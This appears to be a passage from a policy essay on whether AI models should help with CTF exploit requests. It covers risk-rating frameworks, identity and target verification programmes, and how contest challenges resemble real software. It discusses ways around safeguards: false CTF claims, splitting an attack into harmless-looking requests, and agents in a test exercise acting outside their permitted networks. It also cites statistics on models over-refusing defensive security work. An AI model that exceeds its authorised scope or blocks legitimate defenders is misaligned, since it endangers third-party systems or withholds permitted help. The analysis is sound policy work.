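| Likely decision | Help | Help under a permissive policy | Refuse |

The explanation is the easiest case. A textbook would give the same information, and a programmer could use it to protect other software. The intermediate and permissive policies allow a riskier and less common request in the published examples, so they would presumably allow this one. The strictest policy should too, going by its description, but it disallows a request with low risk and moderate benefit in the examples, so its exact cut-off is unclear.

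The supplied challenge is harder to rate. The model would do most of the technical work, but the code looks like a small program written for practice, so an exploit for it would probably have little use elsewhere. If the request's defensive benefit is rated moderate, a model following the permissive policy would presumably help, because that policy allows a riskier and rarer request with otherwise the same ratings. Under the intermediate policy, the model could help or refuse.

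A provider has options between helping freely and refusing. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024) sets out a range of responses: allowing a request, allowing it and monitoring the user, requiring verification first, refusing and monitoring, or simply refusing. Allowing the supplied challenge and monitoring the account would fit its ratings well.

An exploit for the recent CVE could work against every company that hasn't installed the patch. If its defensive benefit is rated negligible, all three example policies would prohibit it. But defenders also use exploits to check whether they are exposed. If a rater gave that use more weight and rated the risk only medium, the permissive policy would probably allow it. The method gives a clear answer here only if raters agree about the risk.

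The age of the CVE also matters. In the 2024 post, Irregular suggests that a provider might refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but help with older ones that most systems should have patched. This rule would allow help with many of the CTF challenges that package old releases of real software, but it would not protect companies that never installed the patch.

Deleting the CTF claim from all three messages would leave every rating unchanged. CTFs still affect the result through expected frequency, because thousands of players send short challenges to models, which makes the request common whether or not this user is a player. The framework therefore accounts for players as a group without relying on any one person's claim.

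Linder and colleagues suggest adding a rating for how often illegitimate users make a request, since the ratio of legitimate to illegitimate use may matter more than legitimate use alone. That ratio would be a likelihood ratio for the request itself. It should stay useful longer than the ratio for a CTF claim, because an attacker can't easily ask about a practice program instead of the real target and still get a useful answer.

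### What the content can't show

The same exploit can serve a contest or an attack, so a model that judges only the technical content will refuse some harmless requests and help with some dangerous ones. It will refuse a player whose challenge uses a recent CVE, even though the help would have harmed nobody. It will also help exploit a short program that looks like a practice challenge but comes from a product in daily use.

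Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that an agent should inspect the target before deciding whether to help. They would always allow work on clear practice targets, including CTF web servers, and always refuse attacks on government, healthcare, power and transport systems. Everything else would depend on context. In their 800 test runs with eight models on realistic websites, the agent examined the site and then refused only 18 times. Inspection is also unavailable to a model in an ordinary chat, which has only the text and files the user supplies.

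*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) argues that intent should affect how a model responds even when the underlying task is the same. The model should give full help when a request is clearly benign, limited help when it's ambiguous, and no dangerous help when it's malicious. The researchers tested 20 models on 115 sets of matched requests and found that the models often failed to adjust. But the benign requests in the test really are benign, because one model wrote them that way and another checked them. The test therefore measures how well a model responds to intent when the wording reveals it truthfully, and a model can't assume that a CTF claim is truthful.

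Their results also suggest that explanations are not always an easy case. When models gave general answers to ambiguous requests, a grading model often judged those answers unsafe because they still revealed useful mechanisms or weak points. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with it in detail were judged unsafe much less often. For a CTF request, a model could do this by demonstrating the technique on a small program it wrote itself.

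The case for ignoring intent is also much weaker when the user admits to bad intentions. Unlike a false CTF claim, a false claim to be an attacker benefits almost nobody. The likelihood ratio for an admission is therefore far below 1 and should stay there. Yuan and colleagues kept this distinction in OpenAI's policy, under which the model refuses a user who states a clear intent to cause harm, even if it would give others the same information. Linder and colleagues point out that a malicious introduction doesn't change the substance of a request, and so doesn't change their ratings. This is a weakness in their framework, because a model can discount a convenient story and still take an admission seriously.

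A badly designed content rule would do the most harm to honest users whose work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examines 2,390 examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students protect networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Telling the model that the user had permission made refusals more common. The study concludes that models should analyse intent.

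But those models were reacting to alarming words, which Linder and colleagues also object to. Their experts gave a request to configure and harden an organisation's security systems the highest grade for defensive benefit, so even a cautious policy based on their ratings has a strong reason to help with it. In response to the wider complaint, they say that considering defensive benefit and expected frequency takes account of the harm of refusing honest users, and that each developer can adjust the thresholds. This works for hardening a network but less well for a student who wants a CTF exploit, because defensive benefit covers only the security of the user or the user's organisation. It doesn't include the chance that the student will protect other people's systems in five years, which was the main argument for helping.

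The ratings can be unreliable. Linder and colleagues report that their experts disagreed about whether extracting data from a Windows account database takes the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. They also consider expected frequency highly subjective and suggest estimating it from real usage data. A company would need an automatic system to rate millions of requests, and they leave it to others to build one.

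An attacker can also split an attack into requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating requests one at a time will miss this, and cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 as an example. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter account of the framework, calls safeguards on individual requests "necessary but not sufficient". Catching a split attack requires a system that examines a user's requests together, which the framework doesn't yet do.

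Linder and colleagues suggest different policies for different levels of verification, to accommodate honest users whose work looks dangerous. A professional tester who had proved their identity could then get the CVE exploit that the model withholds from an anonymous player. A student with a genuine challenge built on the same CVE would also need a way to qualify.

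## The view that access should depend on verifying the user or the target

A professional tester and an attacker can send a model identical requests for an exploit. On this view, an AI company should decide whether to help by checking facts outside the conversation. It can check the person by asking for a passport, an employer's name or a record of published work. It can check the target by asking the user to prove control of a web address, name a contest on the company's register, or run the attack in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment that the company supplies.

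Anthropic gives the main argument for verification in a post about the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Penetration testing, in which an organisation has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses, involves the same steps as a real intrusion. The company writes that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Checking a user's passport can establish who they are, but not whether the target's owner agreed to the work.

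A check is better evidence than a claim because it is harder to fake. Suppose again that nine genuine players ask for a finished exploit for each attacker who does. If half the players can pass a check but only one attacker in a hundred can, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, and the odds that a verified user is genuine rise from 9:1 to 450:1. With the same $10 benefit and one-tenth share as before, the harm a model can risk rises from $900 to $45,000. These pass rates are invented, and there appear to be no published figures on how many attackers pass a real check.

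### What the companies allow by default

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on verified access depend on authorisation and the type of work, and their main help pages on the subject don't mention CTFs. OpenAI bans the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Its Cyber Abuse Policy, which verified users must accept, also covers dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. Players in a genuine CTF are authorised to attack the challenges because the organisers have invited them to, but that authorisation doesn't extend to the organisers' own website.

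The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans content that facilitates malware or the abuse of other people's infrastructure. Google may make educational exceptions, which could cover a CTF. The instructions built into Claude Code have addressed CTFs more directly, telling the model to help with the challenges and to look for clear authorisation before helping with exploit development.

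But an instruction to the model doesn't change the classifiers that run alongside it. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories for this purpose. The CTF examples in the table are illustrative and don't come from Anthropic.

| Category | Intended treatment | Some of what it covers | A CTF request that would probably fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Allow | Debugging, education, taking malware apart | Explain how a memory protection works |
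| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, block a large fraction | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Find the planted flaw in a short program |
| High-risk dual use | Block | Penetration testing, exploit development | Write the exploit that captures the flag |
| Prohibited | Block | Ransomware, denial of service, evading security software | Hide a program on a rival team's server in an attack-and-defence contest |

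If these placements are right, a player can get help with most of a binary exploitation challenge but be blocked at the last step. Anthropic says it will block high-risk work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it considers harmless. Its classifiers allow only requests that look very clearly safe, and the company set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, but Fable's safeguards were reportedly among those that blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

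OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests, uses classifiers, and searches for abuse afterward. By default, its GPT-6 Astra model reviews code and writes patches but won't produce proof-of-concept exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A proof of concept is an exploit that shows a flaw is real, and many CTF challenges require one.

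In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests than it does by default when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk. With GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers instead sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, and affected users could regain access to the stronger one by verifying their identity.

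### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme relaxes the cyber safeguards on its recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. The programme had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October, sets out three levels.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real |
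| Red Team Access | Organisations only, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |

An independent researcher applies for Defense Access from a paid account. The researcher shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, describes the security work, and accepts the programme's terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

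Red Team Access requires much more. The organisation must confirm that it controls its testers' devices, limits their outbound network connections and runs background checks. It must also show evidence of its work, which a testing firm can do with a recent credit for finding a CVE. An in-house team must document its company's security programme, confirm that somebody with authority over each system approves each test in advance, and show professional certificates, public research or a redacted report. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

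Every tier still excludes denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data, and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work. It generally keeps their data to look for misuse.

The tiers fit CTF players badly. Exploit development belongs to Red Team Access, which no individual can join, so a solo player who passes every identity check still isn't clearly entitled to the model's help with the exploit. Ordinary approval covers an organisation's own code and infrastructure, along with independent bug bounty research, in which people look for flaws in a company's products for a reward. A CTF challenge server belongs to the contest organisers, who have invited the attack. That makes playing a CTF similar to bug bounty work, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts.

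### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Daybreak, its wider set of security products, followed in May. Business Today (2026) describes three levels of access then: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with trusted access, and a specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Its help pages now use "Daybreak Access" and "Trusted Access for Cyber" for the same programme.

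Blue is meant for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches. To get it, an individual needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the next step, an identity check, includes a government ID. OpenAI then reviews the application. Even after approval, safeguards stay at the standard level until the user turns Daybreak on for a request. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations instead fill in a form, and an outside company called Persona then verifies the business.

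Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. When OpenAI announced the tiers in August, it said approved individuals could have access to either one. Its newer help page limits Red to approved organisations, with exceptions for some individuals.

This limit matters because Blue does little for people who want exploits. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports an internal test of how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as requests to chain exploits or bypass a login.

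| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI explains that Blue removed the system-level filters but the model itself still refused. The company trained the specialised model to refuse less. An individual who passed the identity check therefore gained almost nothing on this measure. The test measured how often a model responded, not whether its answers worked. Its requests were probably more alarming than a typical student challenge, so Blue may help more with ordinary CTF work than the half-point gain suggests.

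Blue also does less on OpenAI's strongest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. On GPT-6 Astra, it reduces them only for users in an organisation that has Red. Even organisations with Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The more a model could add to an attack, the more proof OpenAI requires, which makes sense if the aim is to limit harm. But players who use less capable models can fall behind in a contest.

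### What an identity check leaves open

A verified user can still lie about a target. A penetration tester with a real employer and a clean record could describe a former client's server as a CTF challenge, and the identity check would not detect the lie. People with approved access can also make CTF claims. The team in the Hacktron case, for example, reportedly had practitioner access.

Both companies require verified users to stay within their authorisation. For in-house teams seeking Red Team Access, Anthropic wants confirmation that the right person approves each test. OpenAI relies partly on legal attestations. These are promises, and neither company's help pages describe staff contacting the owner of each target. The promises deter misuse but don't prevent it. The company knows who made them, and a named person with a job and a professional certificate has more to lose than somebody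 with a throwaway account. Stored conversations also give investigators something to work from afterwards.

Monitoring users after approval is also difficult. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the system to the checks that banks run on customers. A bank learns what a customer's normal activity looks like and investigates when something stands out. But most of an authorised tester's activity would stand out in any other setting. Monitoring testers can work only if the baseline comes from other testers, and even then an attack on an unauthorised server may look much like authorised work.

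Thieves have good reason to target verified accounts, which are worth more to them than ordinary ones. OpenAI responded with its physical-key requirement, which individuals had to meet by 1 October 2026 to keep their access. A user who has lost every sign-in method must wait 48 hours to complete recovery, even with a valid recovery key, and support staff can't bypass the process. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days, and will stop accepting the keys on that tier from 15 December. These measures make stolen passwords and old API keys much less useful, but they don't stop an employee from misusing access or lending it to a friend.

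Companies can also refuse an applicant whose identity isn't in doubt. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risks that capabilities could be diverted and that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Two equally honest security teams could get different answers because they work under different governments.

Verification doesn't affect open-weight models, which anyone can run without permission, so it can only control access to the extra capability of restricted models. Anthropic accepts this for finding flaws. On Fable 5, it aims to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow much of the rest. It is stricter about exploits and blocks their automatic generation in general. Under the standard for finding flaws, a model could solve an old challenge for an anonymous user, since weaker models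 can solve it too. Strict checks make the most sense for new and difficult exploits, where the gap between restricted and freely available models is likely to be largest.

### Checking the target

Before letting an agent attack a website, an AI company could require the user to prove that they control it. Certificate authorities routinely require such proof before vouching for a site. They can give the applicant a random string to publish at the site's address, and if it appears there, they accept that the applicant controls the site. This would suit a business testing its own systems, but a CTF player doesn't control the organisers' server, so the organisers would have to publish the string for everybody. An intruder who had already taken over a website could also pass the check.

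Organisers could register downloadable challenge files by sending the AI company a hash of each one, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. When a player uploaded a file, the company would calculate its hash and look for a match. An attacker couldn't pass off another company's private program as a registered challenge, because its hash would be different. But a player who pasted in a few lines of disassembled code would get no match either. An attacker could also register a sham contest containing the real target, so the AI company would have to vet organisers as well as files.

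A register could also record each contest's rules on AI. LakeCTF bans all language models, so its organisers could ask for models to refuse help with its challenges until the event is over. Finding a file in the register would then be a reason to refuse help to an honest player, even though people usually make CTF claims to get help.

The strongest check would be a sandbox that the AI company runs itself, because the company would then own the target. It would still have to keep the agent inside. OpenAI describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. The instructions named the networks they could attack and some they could not, but the agents had live internet access, and some acted outside the intended boundary. There were 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside systems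 were exposed even though everyone who set up the exercise had permission to run it.

Permission to attack one machine also doesn't limit where an exploit will work. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's diagram shows that the same exploit chain could capture a flag in V8CTF, a Google contest, or lead to the next stage of an attack on the browser. Even if an AI company confirmed that V8CTF is genuine and that the player had entered it, the resulting exploit could still endanger anyone with an unpatched browser. The company therefore needs to judge the technical content of a request as well as check the target, at least when a challenge uses real software.

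Another option is to give users a result without letting them direct the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific output, such as a patch, so the user can't ask for an exploit instead. A practice site could similarly build a tutor that inspects a registered challenge and returns only hints. This would help people who want to learn, but not a player who needs a finished exploit before the contest closes.

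The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes described here include no such contest register or challenge sandbox. Limited-output products exist, but they are for defenders.

### Players who can't qualify

OpenAI refuses Daybreak access to anyone whose identity check shows that they are under 18. That rules out a large part of the CTF community. About 30% of the participants in the 2026 picoCTF contest were in middle or high school. Most of these students are presumably minors, who would be refused even if they had evidence of skill or good character.

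Adult students face lower barriers. They need a paid plan for either programme. OpenAI's programme also requires the physical key and isn't available in every region. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but a student club would struggle to show that it runs background checks and controls its members' laptops. A team with members from several universities has no single institution to apply for it.

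Verification can also leave people who don't qualify worse off than before. In the example at the start of this section, half the players pass the check and almost all the attackers fail, so the odds that an unverified user is genuine drop from 9:1 to about 4.5:1. A company that looked only at those odds would tighten the default for all unverified users, including students who simply lack the right documents. It shouldn't treat the lack of verification as evidence against a person who was never eligible for it.

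Verification also goes wrong for eligible people. In the forum post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April describes passing the identity check on a new account, then being told that verification had failed. OpenAI has also apologised for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed some Blue users' access and told them to reapply. Other applicants have had less trouble. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic approved a researcher three hours after its safeguards had blocked that person's work. Based on early approvals, the newsletter guesses that public work tied to an organisation, such as write-ups, CVEs and conference talks, counts most. Beginners at CTFs have no such work yet, though experienced players often have write-ups to show.

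Access also affects who wins. The finalist in Singapore who lost the use of Opus was competing against some people who still had it. Organisers can ban or allow AI, but they can't easily make access equal when an AI company gives some contestants a more helpful model than others.

Supporters can reply that most students don't need verified access. Both companies intend to let anonymous users learn how attacks work and fix flaws in code, and a model can coach a beginner without writing the exploit. In early 2026, OpenAI said it wanted very few users to need trusted access and planned to judge individual requests in most cases instead of restricting whole accounts. But as models have improved, the pressure has been toward stricter defaults. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading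 models. Students asking for the same kinds of help would presumably face them too.

Contest-issued credentials would address the problem more directly. The AI company would verify the organisers, who would then give each registered player a code. During the contest, the code would relax the safeguards only for that contest's challenges. A 15-year-old could take part through a school without sending a passport to an AI company, and every player would get the same model. The codes would need to be combined with registered files or servers, because otherwise players could use them to attack something else during the contest.

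The companies' current terms don't allow this. OpenAI forbids approved organisations from extending Daybreak to external users. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which an organisation's customers can prompt a model with relaxed safeguards. A modest first step would be a trial with one established contest, whose organisers already know who has registered and which files belong to the event. Small student-run contests would be harder to include, because an attacker could set up a convincing fake.

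## How closely CTF binaries and web challenges resemble production software

Even when a contest is genuine, help with a challenge is more useful for a real attack if the challenge closely resembles software in everyday use. An exploit for a program written for one contest works only on that program, but the technique behind it applies more widely because programmers keep making the same kinds of mistake.

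In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues describe how closely CTF challenges can resemble real software. Often a researcher finds a flaw in a real product and recreates it in a container (a small isolated environment) so that others can practise on it. Players who solve the challenge by hand learn to recognise a whole class of bug, which security researchers keep finding in other products. The group runs a university security society's competition programme, so it has reason to think well of CTFs as training. But tests on real software support its main point that the flaws are much the same. Challenges and real software differ mostly in what surrounds the flaws.

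### Binaries

Most binary exploitation challenges depend on memory errors, which also cause many serious flaws in real software. Languages such as C and C++ let a program write past the end of the space it has set aside (a buffer overflow) or keep using memory after releasing it, as the virtual jukebox at DEF CON did. To test whether AI agents could exploit real flaws, Wang, Schiller and colleagues collected 898 of them in *ExploitGym* (2026). Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs and libraries, including OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, and FFmpeg, which processes video. The rest are in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A student who has exploited an overflow in a challenge understands the basic mistake behind many of these flaws.

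Challenges and real systems also share the main protections against memory errors. Non-executable memory stops the processor from running data as code, so an attacker can't simply send the target code to run. A stack canary is a secret value next to the return address, which records where the program should continue when the current function ends. An overflow that reaches the return address will usually change the canary first, and the program stops when it detects the change. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves code and data to unpredictable addresses each time a program starts, so an attacker who gains control of the program doesn't know which address to make it jump to.

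Challenge authors choose which of these protections to turn on, and Shao and colleagues note that this choice largely sets the difficulty. In an easy challenge, the player may be able to overflow a buffer and run their own code directly. Widely used commercial software normally ships with all three protections. Wang and colleagues had agents attack the 520 flaws in ordinary software with canaries and ASLR off, then repeat their successful attacks with the protections on. GPT-5.5's successes fell from 71 to 10, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly, fell from 107 to 25. Someone who gets help with an unprotected challenge therefore learns only the easier part of most real attacks.

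Program size also used to distinguish challenges from production software, because most challenges are small and a product can have millions of lines of code. Macaulay and colleagues advise organisers not to rely on large programs to slow models down, because models read code so quickly that the size tires only the human players. Removing function names doesn't slow models much either. Small size isn't a reliable sign of a contest anyway. According to SRLabs, one file at the 2025 DEF CON final was 3 megabytes, had no names left in it, and contained more than ten challenges.

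A more lasting difference is that CTF players know there is something to find. A person attacking a product doesn't know whether it has a flaw, or whether a flaw that crashes it could do anything more. Wang and colleagues had no proof that all of their real flaws could be exploited, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early because they judged that a flaw couldn't be exploited. Real software has more flaws, which partly offsets this difference. In 90 of the 210 cases where GPT-5.5 broke in, it used a different flaw from the one it had been given.

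Players also know they have succeeded when they find the flag. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes turning 9,312 CTF challenges into training environments for models, lists explicit success conditions and compact chains of steps among the things CTF challenges add to real CVEs. A model can keep trying until it finds the flag, whereas an intruder on a company's server still has to work out what is there and what is worth taking.

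Players also usually know exactly what software they are attacking. The jukebox program ran with ASLR on, but the SRLabs player's team got it to leak one address inside a standard system library. The parts of a library stay the same distance apart, so the team could then calculate where everything else in it was. This works only if the attacker has the right version of the library.

*Breaking into PostHog* describes how a difference in versions held up an exploit. Jaiswal, a researcher at the security company Hacktron, used Claude to write a browser exploit and attack the servers of PostHog, an analytics company. With Opus 4.6, the exploit worked on his machine but stalled against PostHog, where one memory offset was different. The newer Opus 4.8 solved the problem after a lot of back-and-forth with him, and the whole job took about 36 hours. This is his own account on his company's blog,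 but he includes records of the servers connecting back to him.

Finally, crashes matter less in a contest than in production. A failed exploit often crashes its target, and organisers expect this. Wang and colleagues let their agents request a clean copy of the target at any time. Many real services also restart automatically, but each crash may interrupt customers and leave a record that defenders can find.

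### Web challenges

Web challenges have much in common with real sites, including three kinds of flaw. In an injection attack, a site passes a visitor's text to a database or command line, which treats part of it as an instruction. An access-control flaw lets visitors open something that isn't theirs, for example by changing the order number in a web address. In a deserialisation flaw, a program turns stored data back into the objects it works with, and an attacker who can tamper with the data may get the program to run code.

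Exploits for these flaws carry over from challenges to real sites to different degrees. An access-control exploit depends on one application's own rules, so a challenge solution won't work on other applications, though looking for missing checks is useful on all of them. Injection attempts are easier to reuse on sites with the same kind of database, but modern frameworks prevent many textbook cases by keeping visitors' text separate from commands. A deserialisation exploit depends on which components the application contains, so much of it may work on a real site that uses the same framework as the challenge.

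CTF players may also have the source code, which an outsider attacking a company's private application usually doesn't. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on real web applications, excludes flaws that an outsider could exploit only by knowing details of the source, such as a deserialisation flaw that requires the private names of parts of the program.

The larger differences are in the software surrounding the flaw. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) tested agents on web challenges from the security company XBOW, each a single vulnerable application in its own container. Liu and colleagues instead used 15 real applications, including the publishing system WordPress, containing 110 flaws in total. In one WordPress task, they removed a check on file names from a function in the administration area. An agent had to get into that area and find the function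 among many harmless ones before it could try a textbook attack.

This kind of search was the agents' main problem. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two steps from the starting page, but only 11% of those six steps away. Telling agents which pages were vulnerable raised their success rate by up to 22 percentage points. Jones and colleagues also found that success fell only slightly when they moved the same flaws from bare demonstration servers into realistic websites. Finding the flaw therefore seems to account for much of the extra difficulty of a real site, and a user who already knows which page is vulnerable has overcome that difficulty before asking the model for help.

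Real sites may also have a web application firewall, which blocks incoming requests that look like attacks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that every agent scored zero on the firewall tasks in PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark. That result is more than one model generation old, and agents have since coped with other defences. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, when antivirus software deleted a malicious file, agents changed the file and quickly regained access.

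Agents were worse at avoiding detection. Liu and colleagues also built eight simulated company networks, in which 113 of the 156 machines were decoys that played no part in the attack. Some networks had a simulated defender who reacted to failed logins and noisy scans. The agents wasted effort on machines with no weakness, repeatedly set off honeypots, which are fake services meant to catch intruders, and triggered warnings in the logs. Most CTF players never have to think about these problems. Attack-and-defence contests are a partial exception because, according to SRLabs, many teams disguise their traffic to make their attacks harder to copy.

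However, companies don't always use the available defences, and some production systems are less protected than some contest targets. PostHog was running an outdated version of Chrome with a known flaw, and had turned off the sandbox that normally isolates a compromised browser from the rest of the machine. Jaiswal doesn't mention any alarm during the attack. PostHog's security team contacted him after GitHub, where he was drafting his report, detected the company's passwords in the draft.

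Even a copy of the real application can differ from production in ways that mislead an attacker. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that set up their own copies of about 25 web applications and reported more than 200 flaws, each with a demonstration that it worked. Automated checks left about half of the reports for people to examine. Some of the flaws were exploitable only in a test environment, because the agents had missed settings that were different in production. An attacker who practises on a copy has the same problem and finds out only when the exploit fails on the real site.

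### From teaching exercises to unmodified browsers

A player could truthfully describe an attack on any of the following targets as CTF work.

| Kind of target | Documented example | What the player attacks | What carries over to a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching exercise | "puffin", worth 75 points in the 2023 CSAW qualifier | A small program with a buffer to overflow | The technique |
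| Elite final | The second stage of "Jukebooox" at DEF CON in 2025 | A custom program with a use-after-free flaw and ASLR on | A more advanced technique |
| Challenge built from real CVEs | CVE-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents | Real web applications with published flaws, in containers | Much of the exploit, wherever the flaw remains unpatched |
| Unmodified real software | V8CTF, run by Google | The version of V8 that Google has deployed | The exploit, though an attack on the whole browser may need another stage |

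*CTF for education* (2026) notes that jeopardy challenges tend to be short, while wargames often put the player inside a simulated system and leave them to search it. A wargame therefore teaches more of what an intruder needs, even when the individual vulnerabilities in it are simple.

Elite challenges are harder, but not necessarily more realistic. The jukebox flaw appeared only after a simulated hard drive had failed to write at least 16 times. The SRLabs player's team couldn't trigger it until they captured another team's sound file. They then took control with methods that also work on real programs.

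Other elite challenges have no real counterpart in production software. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two. In one, players had to break a message-signing scheme that couldn't verify signatures, and in the other they had to make a simulated power supply follow a changing voltage. Fewer than a tenth of the human teams solved either one. GPT-5 solved both, but neither solution could be used to break into a company's network.

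CVE-Bench is much closer to real attacks. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the benchmark uses only web flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, and its tasks include reading files, changing a database and logging in as an administrator. The container can still create shortcuts that a real site wouldn't have. In the original version, one task was to make the vulnerable application contact an outside server, but an agent could pass by contacting that server directly.

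In the closest cases, the contest target is the production software itself. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, report that V8CTF offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a given flaw in the deployed version of V8, even if the flaw is already public. V8 runs on billions of devices. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that leading contests sometimes involve zero-days in current systems, so an honest player could end up with an exploit for one.

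### The same overflow in two programs

A small practice program might ask for a name and copy the answer into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. A widely used video library might have the same flaw in the code that reads the title stored in a video file. Both examples are invented, but Wang and colleagues collected flaws like the second.

In the practice program, the player can see the flaw in a page of code. Because the program has no canary or ASLR, they can work out how much text will reach the return address, then overwrite it with the address of a function that prints the flag. Easy challenges often include such a function for the player to use.

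The library needs more work at every stage.

| Step | Practice program | Video library | What AI models had done by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | Answer the program's only question | Find a program that opens outside files with the library, and build a file that gets as far as the flawed code | Opus 4.6 wrote inputs that triggered real flaws, and people checked them |
| Turn the overflow into control | Replace the return address | Get past the canary, or find another value worth overwriting | The strongest models did this for some real flaws, though most attacks failed once protections were on |
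| Choose where to send the program | Use a fixed address | Learn an address despite ASLR, then reuse code that is already in memory | The same tests included ASLR, with the same large drop |
| Match the target's version | Use the file the organisers supplied | Identify the version and settings on each target | Opus 4.8 did this in the PostHog attack, with a person guiding it |
| Avoid crashes and detection | Ask for a restart | Succeed in few attempts without raising an alarm | Agents got past some antivirus software but often set off honeypots |

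Many models can now take the first step, at least for known flaws. Wang and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to write triggering inputs where none existed. Lee and Brumley gave eight publicly available models the fix for each of 41 V8 flaws, and the models reached the flawed code almost every time. Taking control was much harder. With the normal protections on, only one public model ran its own code, and only for one flaw, while Mythos Preview did so for 18.

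The evidence on the next two steps also has limits. Wang and colleagues gave the agents a triggering input, a description of the flaw and the program's source code, so an attacker starting with less would have more to do. But each agent had only one two-hour attempt, and Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when the researchers extended the limit to six hours. The test also covered many kinds of memory errors, and a canary protects against only some of them. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do today.

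Open-weight models seem to be behind on the later steps. Jaiswal asked several models to build the browser exploit he had used on PostHog. Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 completed it. Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2 escaped V8's internal sandbox but couldn't then run their own code, even with hints. He tried only a few models on one exploit, so the gap could differ on others.

The two examples can overlap. A challenge author could compile the real video library without canaries so that students could concentrate on the overflow. A model that solved this challenge would have built the file that reaches the flaw and worked out how to gain control when there are no canaries. An attacker would still have to get past the protections and adapt the exploit to each target, but could start from that work. Wang and colleagues warn that skilled attackers could turn an agent's partial work into a complete exploit. A model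 therefore can't treat an unprotected target as harmless if its code comes from real software.

### What a request reveals about its target

Points, a playful description and a hidden flag are the weakest signs that a target is for practice. They don't affect how a program works, so anyone can add them to real software. Researchers routinely do this. Wang and colleagues, for example, put a flag in the environment for each of their 898 real flaws. A local address is also weak evidence, because it doesn't show which machine is responding.

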